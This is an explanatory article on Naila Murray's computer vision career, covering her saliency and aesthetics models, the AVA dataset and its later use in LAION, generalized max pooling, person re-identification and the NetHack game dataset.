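# Naila Murray: from computer vision research to directing research at Meta FAIR

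## Education and doctoral research in Barcelona, to 2012

Naila Murray is a computer vision researcher from Trinidad and Tobago and a director of AI research at Meta. Computer vision is the part of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Murray's early papers were about which parts of an image draw the eye and which photographs viewers find beautiful.

Naila Murray received a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Princeton University in 2007 and a doctorate from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 2012. In 2013 she joined Xerox Research Centre Europe, a laboratory in Meylan, France, as a research scientist. She led its computer vision team from 2015 to 2019, staying after the laboratory was sold and became NAVER LABS Europe, and was made director of science there in 2019. In 2020 she moved to FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's long-term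 research laboratory. These dates come from TWIML's *Naila Murray*, a biography on the machine-learning podcast's guest page. Her current post as director began in September 2023, according to a staff-directory profile, The Org's *Naila Murray*. She is also a co-editor-in-chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a journal with public peer review, according to the Five Islands AI Conference's *Naila Murray, PhD*.

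Murray took a somewhat indirect route from electrical engineering to vision research. The Org lists an undated job as a finance analyst at JPMorgan Chase and a master's degree in computer vision and artificial intelligence from the Barcelona university. In *Dr. Naila Murray*, a podcast interview about Caribbean careers in technology, Moyou (2023) suggests that her path was less deliberate than it may seem.

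Murray did her doctoral research at the Computer Vision Centre, an institute on the university's campus. According to the university's record, Xavier Otazu and Maria Vanrell supervised her thesis, *Predicting saliency and aesthetics in images: a bottom-up perspective*. "Bottom-up" refers to responses that the image itself triggers through colour, contrast and edges, rather than those that depend on what the viewer knows or is looking for. Murray explained her motive in *Què atrau la nostra atenció visual?* (2013), a Catalan article for the university's outreach magazine, UABDivulga. She wrote that where people look and what they like might share perceptual mechanisms, so a model of one could help to predict the other.

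### How computers described images before deep learning

Murray did her doctorate in the last years before deep neural networks became the dominant method in computer vision. Deep networks learn from examples which features of an image matter. Before that, researchers designed the features by hand and trained only the last step, the classifier, on examples.

The usual starting point was the local descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises a small patch of an image. The best-known kind, SIFT, uses 128 numbers to record how strongly brightness changes in each direction within the patch. Other descriptors record colour. A photograph yields hundreds or thousands of these lists, and the number varies between photographs, but a standard classifier needs one list of fixed length for every image.

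Fisher vectors solved that problem. Florent Perronnin, later one of Murray's co-authors, introduced them to image classification with Christopher Dance in 2007. The method first models typical patches by fitting a mixture of K Gaussians (bell curves), each with a mean μ and a spread σ, to descriptors from many images. For a new image, the computer works out how likely each descriptor x is to belong to each Gaussian and calculates its deviation from that Gaussian's mean, (x − μ)/σ. It averages these deviations over the image, weighting them by the likelihoods, and does the same for the squared deviations, which show whether the image's patches are more or less spread out than usual. If each descriptor has D numbers, the result is a single vector of 2 × K × D numbers, or 16,384 with 64 Gaussians and uncompressed SIFT descriptors. Older methods only counted how many patches fell near each typical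 patch. The Fisher vector also records the direction and size of the differences, so a very simple classifier can work with it. A linear support vector machine, the common choice, learns one weight for each number in the vector, adds up the weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold.

### Predicting where people look

A saliency map predicts how strongly each point of an image attracts a viewer's gaze. Many models compute this map from the image alone by filtering the image at several scales, comparing each spot with its surroundings and combining the results. In *Saliency Estimation Using a Non-Parametric Low-Level Vision Model*, presented at the CVPR conference, Murray, Vanrell, Otazu and C. Alejandro Parraga (2011) argued that this approach had no settled way of combining the scales and required modellers to pick too many of the parameters by hand. They based their solution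 on a model of how colours appear to viewers.

Otazu, Parraga and Vanrell had already built that model to predict illusions in which two physically identical patches look different because of their surroundings. Human vision exaggerates some local differences and smooths others away. The 2011 paper's hypothesis was that the places where vision exaggerates differences also attract the gaze.

The computation first splits the image into three opponent channels, one for intensity and two for colour, consistent with what is known of early human vision. A wavelet transform then breaks each channel into planes, each holding the detail at one scale, s, and one orientation (horizontal, vertical or diagonal). Each scale is twice as coarse as the one before, so an image 1,024 pixels wide gives ten scales. The value ω at each point in a plane measures the local contrast there.

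The model then compares each point with its surroundings. It sums the squared ω values in a central window and in the region around it, divides the central sum by the surrounding one, and squares the result to get r. From this it computes z = r²/(1 + r²), which lies between 0 and 1. The value of z is close to 1 where the centre is much more active than its surroundings and close to 0 where the surroundings dominate.

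How much a given z matters depends on scale, because people see detail of some sizes better than others. The model therefore turns z into a weight with an extended contrast sensitivity function:

α = z · g(s) + k(s)

Here g(s) is a lopsided bell curve that peaks at an intermediate scale, and k(s) is a floor that keeps the weight above zero. Murray and colleagues fitted the parameters of both curves to data from earlier experiments in which people had matched the brightness or colour of patches seen in different surroundings. The fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with those matches.

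Murray and colleagues adapted the colour model to predict saliency with a small change. The colour model predicts how an image looks by multiplying every ω by its α and applying the inverse wavelet transform, which rebuilds a picture. For saliency, they left out ω and applied the inverse transform to the α weights alone, producing a map of how strongly vision would enhance each point. They made one map for each of the three channels and combined them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

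"Non-parametric" in the title is a generous description, since the sensitivity function has six fitted parameters for intensity and six for colour. These came from experiments on colour appearance and were not tuned to eye movements. Murray and colleagues did use eye movements to set the window size. They based it on clusters of fixations on 20 images, which gave a central window of 27 pixels and a surround of 54. Those images belong to one of the two datasets on which they then tested the model, so there was a small overlap between fitting and testing.

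That dataset, from Neil Bruce and John Tsotsos, has 120 colour photographs with the eye fixations of 20 people. The other, from Tilke Judd and colleagues, has 1,003 images viewed by 15 people, and Murray and colleagues used the 463 images of one standard size. They compared their model with five others on the first dataset, including the influential model of Laurent Itti and colleagues and more recent ones by Gao, by Zhang, and by Seo and Milanfar. They reported comparisons with two models on the second dataset.

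People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a model can score well by predicting the centre. To prevent this, the test compared the points where people looked in an image with points where people had looked in another image chosen at random. One measure, the area under the ROC curve (AROC), is the chance that a fixation from the image itself gets a higher saliency value than a comparison point; guessing gives 0.5. The other, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the saliency values of the two groups differ. Higher scores are better on both measures.

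| Model | Bruce–Tsotsos: AROC | Bruce–Tsotsos: KL | Judd: AROC | Judd: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itti and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.113 | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 0.640 | 0.154 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.657 | 0.210 | – | – |
| Bruce and Tsotsos | 0.673 | 0.203 | 0.650 | 0.263 |
| Seo and Milanfar | 0.677 | 0.343 | 0.646 | 0.270 |
| Murray and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.427 | 0.664 | 0.279 |

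The new model scored highest in every comparison, but only narrowly on the Judd images. Those images contain more people, faces and text, which attract the eye for reasons that no bottom-up model represents. The paper's standard errors are very small, below 0.001 for AROC, but they reflect only the random choice of comparison points over 100 repetitions, not how much the scores would vary with a different set of photographs.

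In a more direct test of the hypothesis, Murray and colleagues shifted the peak of the intensity curve to finer and coarser scales and measured the effect on gaze prediction. Predictions were best with the peak at scale 4 or 5, depending on the measure, and the colour-matching data had independently put it at 4. This agreement is decent evidence that colour appearance and attention draw on similar early processing, although a model can predict behaviour well without working the way the brain does.

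The journal version, *Low-level spatiochromatic grouping for saliency estimation* (2013), named the model SIM, for "saliency by induction mechanisms", and added geometrical grouplets, which represent the image in a way that strengthens complex local features such as corners and line endings and weakens plain edges. The thesis summary in the Computer Vision Centre's *Predicting Saliency and Aesthetics in Images* (2012) reports that grouplets improved the prediction of eye fixations on both datasets. The university repository lists 342 Scopus citations and 259 Web of Science citations for the 2011 paper by Murray and colleagues.

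### AVA and the study of what people like

The thesis's other subject was the beauty of photographs, where research was held back by a lack of suitable data. Nobody had trained an aesthetic model on more than about 20,000 images, and some existing collections made the task too easy. CUHK, for example, kept only the top and bottom tenth of 60,000 photographs, and classifiers had already passed 90% accuracy on it. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) introduced a database of more than 250,000 images, including photographs that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Luca Marchesotti and Perronnin worked at Xerox, where Murray went the following year.

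The photographs and votes in AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) come from dpchallenge.com, where amateur and professional photographers enter pictures in themed contests, such as "Skyscape", and score one another's entries from 1 to 10. Murray and two colleagues collected about 255,000 photographs from 1,447 contests, which they reduced to 963 by merging those with identical titles and descriptions. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210. About 200,000 photographs have at least one of 66 subject tags, such as "landscape" or "family". For style, they chose 72 contests about technique and combined them into 14 labels, including long exposure, silhouettes and the rule of thirds, which cover about 14,000 photographs.

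AVA keeps the whole distribution of votes for each photograph, and much of the paper describes those distributions. A bell curve fits well for photographs with a mean score between 2 and 8, which is 99.77% of them. Closer to the ends of the scale, the votes bunch up against the limit and the curve becomes lopsided. Among photographs with similar averages, the ones that divided voters seemed to be mostly unconventional in subject or technique. An entry for the contest "Faceless" had an unremarkable average of 5.46 but a variance of 5.27; the comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. This part of the analysis relies on examples, not a statistical test.

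A contest's theme also affected its scores. "At Rest", "Despair" and "Fear" were among the lowest-scoring contests, with averages between 4.7 and 4.9, and Murray and colleagues inferred that gloomy or subdued themes lower scores. Four of the five contests with the most votes per image had nudes or lingerie as their theme.

The first classifiers on AVA used linear support vector machines, with Fisher vectors computed from SIFT and colour descriptors, to sort photographs into high and low quality. Murray and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves without singling out a headline figure, and focused on what affected accuracy. Adding training images helped, with diminishing returns. Increasing the number of Gaussians from 64 to 512 raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Leaving out training photographs with average scores near 5 raised accuracy for the same number of images,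 even though the test set still contained such borderline cases. A smaller training set with clearer examples could therefore match a larger one.

Eight classifiers, each trained on one kind of subject, outperformed a general classifier trained on equally few images. But a general classifier trained on 150,000 images outperformed the specialists in all eight categories with colour descriptors, and in five of the eight with SIFT. Recognising the 14 styles was harder. Combining three types of descriptor gave a mean average precision of 53.85%, a measure of how consistently the right photographs rank at the top.

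Murray then connected the thesis's two subjects, saliency and aesthetics, by using the centre-surround weights of the saliency model to describe a photograph's aesthetic qualities. According to the Computer Vision Centre's summary, classifiers that used these features matched the best results of the time, which supports the thesis's more modest claim that low-level cues play a part in what people find beautiful. Murray continued to work on both subjects at Xerox. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014), Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin used AVA to learn visual attributes that people can name.

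### AVA's later uses and whose taste it carries

AVA became a standard benchmark for photo assessment and remained one after neural networks replaced Fisher vectors. Its widest influence came ten years after publication, through LAION, a non-profit founded by the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann that publishes open datasets for AI. LAION-5B, one of its collections, links to more than five billion captioned web images, many of poor quality, and Schuhmann wanted to pick out the attractive ones automatically.

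*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the tool, which uses OpenAI's CLIP model to turn each image into a vector and a simple linear model to predict from that vector how a person would score the image from 1 to 10. The first version did not use AVA, but the second was trained on AVA's roughly 250,000 photographs and two newer sets, one of AI-generated pictures and one of logos. Other versions had slightly lower prediction error, but Schuhmann chose the linear one because its ranking of LAION images looked best to him. About 600 million images scored 5 or higher, and the team behind Stable Diffusion, an early open image generator, used them to train the generator's first version. The predictor was later used for video as well. *Aesthetic Scoring* (2024), a page in the code of the video generator Open-Sora, gives 5.5 as the threshold for fair aesthetics and 6.5 for good.

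In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which images the predictor scores highly. They ran it on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Most of these were oil paintings and Japanese woodblock prints, and none were African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian art. Medium may explain some of this, since many of the museum's images are photographs of objects, and the predictor scores flat, figurative pictures higher. But there was a clear pattern among paintings too. In a second collection, of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of realistic street scenes, scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mention women passed the cut-off more often than chance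 would predict, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often.

Such scores may not simply reflect social prejudice. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) changed only the lightness of the skin in portraits, in small steps, and had four automatic scorers, including LAION's, rate the results. On 54 AI-generated portraits, LAION's predictor gave higher scores as the skin became darker. On 210 photographs of real people, that effect nearly disappeared. The unaltered photographs scored highest, and either lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score. Applying the same change to everything except the skin lowered it by about as much. LAION's predictor therefore seems to penalise departures from the original photograph more than it favours a skin tone, although only one of the other three scorers showed the same pattern on real faces. Xu sees this as support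 for Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty. Xu did not test their findings about captions and non-Western art.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from AVA, which supplied about 60% of the predictor's training images. Taylor and colleagues point out that nearly all of AVA's photographs and votes came from users of an English-language photography site between 2002 and 2012, and that most of these users were probably Western. They suggest that the predominance of photographs may explain why realistic pictures score highly. CLIP, which supplies the predictor's only input, could also contribute to the tilt.

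Taylor and colleagues' objection to how Schuhmann used AVA is better founded. Voters on dpchallenge.com judged how good a photograph was as an entry on a given theme, so a 6 for "Fear" and a 6 for "Skyscape" are not the same judgement. LAION's predictor treats both as ratings of how much someone likes a picture in general. It also learned only from the average vote, which leaves out the disagreement among voters that AVA had preserved. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin had warned in 2012 that without the context of the votes it is hard to know what an aesthetic classifier has learned. Taylor and colleagues also object to AVA itself, because the members of dpchallenge.com had not consented to the collection of their photographs or votes.

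## Research and team leadership at Xerox and NAVER LABS Europe, 2013 to 2020

Murray spent seven years at the laboratory in Meylan, first as a research scientist, then as head of the computer vision team from 2015 and director of science from 2019. The South Korean internet company NAVER bought the laboratory in 2017, according to NAVER LABS Europe's *The European Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (ECSCW) 2025* (2025), a notice about a research prize. A press list from NAVER LABS Europe (2019) includes an article on five challenges for AI development in Europe, with an interview of Murray.

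Her research moved to deep learning along with the field. In 2014 she was still improving Fisher vectors, and by 2016 she was training deep networks to predict attention, which had been the subject of her doctorate.

### Generalized max pooling

Murray's main contribution to the older methods concerned pooling, the step that combines an image's encoded patches into one vector. Pooling usually adds or averages the patches, which gives common ones the most influence. This is a problem for fine-grained classification, the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species. Most patches in a photograph of a bird may show sky or leaves, and only a few may show the markings that identify the species.

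Max-pooling already addressed this problem for the simplest encoding, the bag of visual words, which assigns each patch to the nearest of a fixed set of typical patches. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each position instead of the sum, so it records whether a typical patch occurs but not how often. It does not suit Fisher vectors, because it treats every position separately and the numbers in a Fisher vector are strongly related.

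Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Generalized Max Pooling*, a CVPR paper, extended the remedy to any encoding. They started from a property of max-pooling on visual words: the pooled vector has the same dot product with every encoded patch, common or rare. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, is also the measure of similarity that a linear classifier uses. Murray and Perronnin therefore looked for a pooled vector ξ with

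φₙᵀξ = 1 for every encoded patch φₙ

The choice of 1 is arbitrary, since they rescale the final vector to unit length anyway. With the encoded patches as the columns of a matrix Φ, the condition becomes Φᵀξ = **1**, where **1** is a column of ones. Such a system may have no exact solution or infinitely many, so they minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the size of ξ:

‖Φᵀξ − **1**‖² + λ‖ξ‖²

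This is ridge regression, and its solution is

ξ = (ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹Φ**1**

The last part, Φ**1**, is the ordinary sum of the patches. The inverse matrix in front of it shrinks this sum along the directions in which many patches point. As λ grows, the result approaches a scaled version of the ordinary sum.

Suppose an image has nine identical sky patches, each encoded as (1, 0), and one bird patch, encoded as (0, 1). Adding the ten vectors gives (9, 1). The matrix ΦΦᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the formula divides the first number in the sum by 9 + λ and the second by 1 + λ. The result is (1, 1) at λ = 0 and (0.9, 0.5) at λ = 1.

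The new method helps distinguish the first image from a second one with the same sky and a different bird, whose patch is perpendicular to both of the others. After rescaling to unit length, the two summed vectors have a similarity of 0.99, so a classifier can hardly tell them apart. The new method lowers the similarity to 0.76 at λ = 1 and to 0.5 at λ = 0.

Weighting the patches before adding them gives the same result. The weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹**1**, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of patches. In the example with λ = 1, each sky patch gets a weight of 0.1 and the bird patch gets 0.5. Murray and Perronnin drew these weights as maps over photographs of birds and noted how much they resembled the saliency maps that predict gaze. However, the calculation does not identify the bird, and it would give a lone lamp post a high weight for the same reason.

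They tested the method on four fine-grained datasets and on PASCAL VOC 2007, a general benchmark with 20 classes. The table gives results for Fisher vectors with 256 Gaussians, combining SIFT and colour descriptors. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for VOC, which uses mean average precision. Power normalisation, the older fix, raises the size of each number in the summed vector to a power below one, which reduces large values more than small ones.

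| Dataset | Sum | Sum + power normalisation | Generalized max pooling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 54.7 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Birds, 2010 edition | 7.1 | 14.2 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Birds, 2011 edition | 13.2 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| Cats and dogs | 40.5 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| Flowers | 77.2 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The new method beat plain summing by about 10 points on average. It beat power normalisation by only 0.4 points on average, and did worse on two of the five datasets. This was a hard comparison because Murray and Perronnin chose the best power for each dataset and descriptor. The average lead over power normalisation was larger with 16 Gaussians, at 2.8 points. With fewer Gaussians, more patches share each one, and common patches outweigh rare ones more.

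It helped most with the efficient match kernel, an encoding that does not sort patches into groups and for which they knew of no earlier fix. Accuracy on the 2011 birds rose from 6.0% to 24.8%. The table's best result for those birds, 33.3%, was far below the 56.8% that another group had reached using hand-marked boxes around the birds and a detector for their parts.

Xerox patented the weighting scheme in *Weighting scheme for pooling image descriptors* (2016), which lists Murray and Perronnin as inventors. The two also worked with Philippe-Henri Gosselin and Hervé Jégou on *Revisiting the Fisher vector for fine-grained classification*, a 2014 journal article listed on dblp's *Florent Perronnin* page.

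### From classification to image search

Jégou and Andrew Zisserman, of Oxford, had presented a similar idea at the same 2014 conference. The four researchers compared the two methods in *Interferences in match kernels*, a 2016 preprint that became a journal article in 2017. They studied image search, where the task is to find other photographs of the same object or building. The dot product of two images' summed patch vectors equals the sum of the similarities between every patch in one image and every patch in the other. Thousands of slight resemblances between unrelated patches can therefore add up to a high score, an effect the researchers called interference. Repeated structures such as rows of windows make it worse.

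Jégou and Zisserman's method, democratic aggregation, chooses weights so that every patch contributes equally to the image's similarity with itself. In the sky and bird example, each sky patch gets a weight of 1/3 and the bird patch a weight of 1, which gives (3, 1). The sky still counts for more than the bird, but much less than in the plain sum. For visual words in general, the method is equivalent to taking the square root of each count, which researchers already knew worked well.

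The best system combined generalized max pooling with an encoding called triangulation embedding and a rotation of the vectors before power normalisation. On about 5,000 photographs of Oxford buildings, it reached a mean average precision of 70.0%, compared with 67.0% for democratic aggregation and 63.0% for summing. Adding 100,000 unrelated images lowered the scores to 64.4%, 60.2% and 55.0%, which widened the system's lead. With Fisher vectors and the same rotation, however, democratic aggregation scored higher than generalized max pooling.

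With 64 typical patches and triangulation embedding, generalized max pooling took 9.9 seconds of processor time per image, compared with 0.06 for summing. Murray and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was not worthwhile with more than 128 typical patches, since a larger set already reduces interference.

By then neural networks were catching up. In the 2016 comparison, the hand-designed system still scored higher on the Oxford photographs when vectors could be long. When its vectors were compressed to 128 numbers, it scored 44.4%, compared with 55.7% for features from a network that another group had retrained on landmarks. Deep learning has since replaced SIFT descriptors, Fisher vectors and triangulation embeddings as the standard tool for classification and search.

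Pooling was still needed after the change to neural networks, which also have to combine what they compute at different places in an image. Simon, Gao and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Generalized Orderless Pooling Performs Implicit Salient Matching* that most networks at the time averaged these values as a final step. They instead let the network learn how to pool. *Deep Generalized Max Pooling* (2019) turned Murray and Perronnin's formula into a network layer that replaces the averaging step.

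### A neural network for saliency

Murray's 2011 saliency model compared each point with its surroundings in a fixed way and used a dozen fitted parameters for contrast sensitivity. In a 2016 CVPR paper, *End-to-End Saliency Mapping via Probability Distribution Prediction*, Jetley, Murray and Vig replaced that pipeline with a neural network of about 15.5 million weights. Saumya Jetley was at Oxford, and Eleonora Vig worked with Murray at Xerox.

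The network begins with the convolutional layers of VGGNet, an existing model for recognising objects. Three new layers reduce their output to one map, which the system enlarges to the size of the image. Eye-tracking datasets were too small to train a network of this size from scratch, so Jetley and colleagues started from VGGNet's trained weights and then used SALICON, a collection of 20,000 images. SALICON's volunteers saw a blurred picture and moved a mouse to sharpen the part they wanted to look at. The mouse data generally agree well with real eye movements, but poorly on some images.

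The new idea was in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Earlier networks treated saliency as a regression problem and penalised the difference at each pixel. Jetley and colleagues treated the map as a probability distribution over all the pixels, since looking at one place means not looking at another. A softmax function turns the network's outputs x into probabilities that add up to 1:

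pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

They made the target distribution g by blurring the recorded fixations, rescaling the result to the range 0 to 1 and applying the same function. This makes the target rather flat, because the most-viewed pixel can have at most e (about 2.7) times the probability of the least-viewed one. The values are better understood as a convenient training target than as actual probabilities of a fixation.

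Of the seven losses that they compared, the best was the Bhattacharyya distance:

L = −ln Σᵢ √(pᵢgᵢ)

The sum is 1 when the two distributions are identical, which makes the loss zero, and it shrinks as they overlap less. Jetley and colleagues attributed the loss's success to its tolerance of outliers, since recorded fixations include stray glances. The table shows the results on 5,000 SALICON validation images. Correlation compares the predicted map with the recorded one. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how many standard deviations the predicted values at fixated points are above the map's average.

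| Loss | Correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.667 | 2.108 |
| Huber | 0.684 | 2.177 |
| χ² divergence | 0.711 | 2.337 |
| Total variation | 0.716 | 2.385 |
| Cosine | 0.717 | 2.363 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.724 | 2.371 |
| Bhattacharyya | 0.740 | 2.419 |

The winning loss raised NSS by about 15% over the Euclidean loss, the standard choice for regression, but by only 2% over Kullback–Leibler. These are the best validation scores for each loss, with no measure of variation between training runs. The results therefore support treating saliency as a distribution more strongly than they support using this particular distance.

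On SALICON's held-out test images, the network's correlation was 0.765, compared with 0.596 for the best earlier entry. On MIT-300, a benchmark of 300 images with real eye tracking, it scored 0.70, behind a larger network called DeepFix, which scored 0.78. Jetley and colleagues did not test Murray's 2011 model.

After fewer than 50 training images, the network had learned by itself to mark areas that contrast with their surroundings, one of the earlier model's central ideas. After fewer than 100, it marked faces, which that model could not represent. It also learned to mark text fairly quickly, but less strongly than faces, probably because fewer training images contained text.

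In Xerox's undated profile *Naila Murray: Teaching machines to see*, Murray described two applications of her attention research. One helped enforce car-pool tolls by removing irrelevant background before a system counted the people in a car. The other, a phone app to explain the buttons in an unfamiliar car, used attention to find the parts of the interior worth scanning.

### Predicting and generating attractive photographs

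Murray and Albert Gordo worked with Jon Almazán and Perronnin on LEWIS, a 2015 method for representing images of words together with their meanings. Murray later returned with Gordo to AVA, the database of rated photographs. In *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, Murray and Gordo (2017) trained a network to predict the whole distribution of a photograph's votes, not just the average.

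Most networks of the time cropped or squashed every image to a fixed size, which spoils the composition. Murray and Gordo kept the original proportions and divided each image's features into a three-by-three grid, so that images of any shape produced a vector of the same length. They also used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. In a test with a VGGNet version of the model, this raised the correlation between predicted and actual average scores from 0.560 to 0.665.

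The final model, built on the deeper ResNet-101 network, reached a correlation of 0.709, against 0.558 for the best earlier result. It sorted photographs into high and low quality with 80.3% accuracy, compared with 78.2% before. It did badly on photographs with very high or very low ratings, of which AVA has few. Murray and Gordo also found that changes too small to see could raise the predicted average rating of most photographs, in some cases by a point or more, which is a serious weakness for any system that ranks images people have a reason to promote.

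In *PFAGAN* (2019), her only paper of this period as sole author, Murray moved from judging photographs to generating them. She used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Her generator took two inputs, the type of scene and the target aesthetic score. NAVER's patent application for the design was published in 2021 as *Neural Network For Generating Images Trained With A Generative Adversarial Network*. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion have since replaced these networks for most image generation.

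### Recognising people across cameras

Person re-identification matches images of the same person from different cameras. It has direct uses in surveillance, because an operator can follow someone from camera to camera without knowing the person's name. *Person Re-identification*, a survey by Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann (2016), defines the aim as "spotting a person of interest in other cameras". Murray wrote *Re-ID done right* (2018) with Almazán, Diane Larlus and Bojana Gajić, an intern from the Computer Vision Centre in Barcelona. The paper names surveillance and image retrieval as applications and does not discuss privacy or misuse.

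Rival methods added components to locate body parts or estimate poses. Almazán and colleagues argued that a plain network could do better with careful training. It turns each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers and learns from sets of three images: a query q, another image of the same person d⁺ and an image of someone else d⁻. The loss is

L = max(0, m + qᵀd⁻ − qᵀd⁺)

The loss is zero once the correct match is more similar to the query than the wrong one by a margin m of 0.1. Training focuses on the sets the network still gets most wrong.

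On Market-1501, a benchmark with 1,501 people and six cameras, the full system reached a mean average precision of 81.2%, compared with 73.1% for the best published method. Almazán and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The score fell to 75.9% without the random blocks of noise that they placed over training images to imitate obstructions. A smaller network gave 76.3%. Skipping an earlier stage, in which the network learned to identify the people in the training set, gave 77.1%, and smaller images gave 78.2%. Replacing max-pooling with averaging lowered the score by only about one point.

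The gains over earlier work were larger on three other datasets, at 12 to 15 points. Heat maps showed that the network used details such as the hems of shorts, the edges of sleeves, bag straps and writing on shirts. It matched people largely by what they wore and carried, so it would probably fail to match someone who had changed clothes.

Image matching also has less sensitive uses, such as shopping. Murray's papers include a 2019 workshop paper on finding fashion items in photographs from different sources, according to the CSAuthors bibliography.

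### Training data from game engines

Murray also worked on synthetic data, which reduces the need to film and label real scenes. A game engine stores the position of every object, so it can label each pixel exactly. In 2016, Adrien Gaidon and colleagues released the original Virtual KITTI, which recreated five real driving videos from the KITTI benchmark. According to *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), it had 35 synthetic videos and about 17,000 frames, with labels for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth.

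Yohann Cabon, Murray and Martin Humenberger rebuilt the Virtual KITTI dataset with more realistic lighting in *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020). They repeated the original experiments and added others, including tests of estimating the camera's position and judging depth from one image or a pair. They presented synthetic data as a cheap supplement to real recordings, not a complete replacement.

*Generating Human Action Videos by Coupling 3D Game Engines and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2019) applied the approach to people in motion. A statistical model determines the elements of each scene, and a game engine renders the video. César Roberto de Souza, Gaidon, Cabon and Antonio López had presented an earlier version at CVPR in 2017, according to the conference programme of NAVER LABS Europe (2017). Murray joined them for the longer journal article.

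## Research and management at Meta FAIR since 2020

According to The Org, Murray joined Meta as a senior research manager in October 2020 and became a director in September 2023. Moyou introduced her in May 2023 as a research engineering manager, probably another name for the first job. By 2024 she was a director in London. heise online's 2024 interview *Meta AI* describes her team as interdisciplinary, working on language processing, neural networks and other methods.

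The introduction to the same interview calls Murray "Meta's Head of AI Research", which overstates her position. She was a director at FAIR, which Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, headed at the time. Fortune (2025) dates the start of Pineau's leadership to 2023. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908*, Pineau described leading FAIR across laboratories in the United States and Europe.

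Public sources give little detail about Murray's day-to-day work. Meta's advert for a similar post with an emphasis on robotics, *Director, AI Research*, gives a general idea of the job. Meta seeks someone who can manage leading researchers, drive projects and maintain the culture of a local team, and who has published as both first and last author. In machine learning, the last author usually supervised the work. Murray was last author on the 2022 and 2023 papers described below, and the first author of the second was an intern at FAIR.

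Her first publications after the move were on subjects close to her earlier work. CSAuthors lists two 2021 papers, on fashion search and on dividing videos into separate actions, and two 2022 papers on few-shot object detection, which means learning to find a new category of object from a handful of examples. Her next three papers moved from game-playing agents to language models.

### A dataset of recorded NetHack games

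NetHack is a video game in which the player descends through a dungeon drawn in text, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out. The game generates a new dungeon each time, shows only part of it and assigns the player a random character. A game can last tens of thousands of steps, and people can take years of play to win their first.

These features make NetHack difficult for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise its score. At a 2021 competition, hand-written bots easily beat the trained agents. The winning bot, AutoAscend, follows a priority list of routines and uses no neural network. Its median score was almost three times that of the best neural agent.

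Agents for some other hard games, such as StarCraft, had learned partly from recordings of human play. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) supplied recordings of NetHack games. The human games came from a public server, nethack.alt.org, which had stored them between 2009 and 2020, and the rest came from running AutoAscend.

| | Human games | AutoAscend games |
|---|---|---|
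| Games | 1,511,228 | 109,545 |
| Steps | 9.9 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Players | 48,454 | 1 bot |
| Contents | Screens | Screens, key presses and scores |
| Compressed size | 229 GB | 97 GB |
| Mean score | 127,218 | 10,105 |
| Median score | 836 | 5,422 |

The human mean is higher than the median because a small number of experts scored extremely high. Most games ended early, but about 22,000, or 1.5%, were wins. AutoAscend's scores varied much less, and its mean score put it just inside the top 15% of human players.

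Low cost was a major aim of the NetHack dataset's design. Researchers could already get recordings of StarCraft and Minecraft, but training on them took more computing power than most universities have. The human NetHack games fit on a $30 drive, and ten processors can read them all in under 15 hours.

Hambro and colleagues then trained some agents only on imitating the recordings, others only on playing the game, and a third group on both at once. In a variant called kickstarting, an agent that had learned to imitate the recordings guided a second agent as it played. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

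| Training method | AutoAscend games, random character | AutoAscend games, human monk | Human games, random character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 554 | 1,058 | 5 |
| Play only (no recordings) | 868 | 2,046 | 868 |
| Kickstarting | 962 | 2,090 | 245 |
| Play and imitation together | 1,282 | 2,809 | 884 |

With random characters, adding AutoAscend's games to ordinary play raised the score by almost half, but it was still only an eighth of AutoAscend's average and about a hundredth of the human average. NetHack players call anyone who scores below 2,000 points a beginner.

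The human recordings hardly helped, probably in large part because they show the screen but not the keys that the player pressed, so there is no action to copy. Hambro and colleagues trained another model to guess the key from two consecutive screens, but they trained it on random play, which reaches very little of the game. They suggested using a more capable player to produce the training examples. Their results therefore reflect the difficulty of learning from screens alone more than the value of human expertise.

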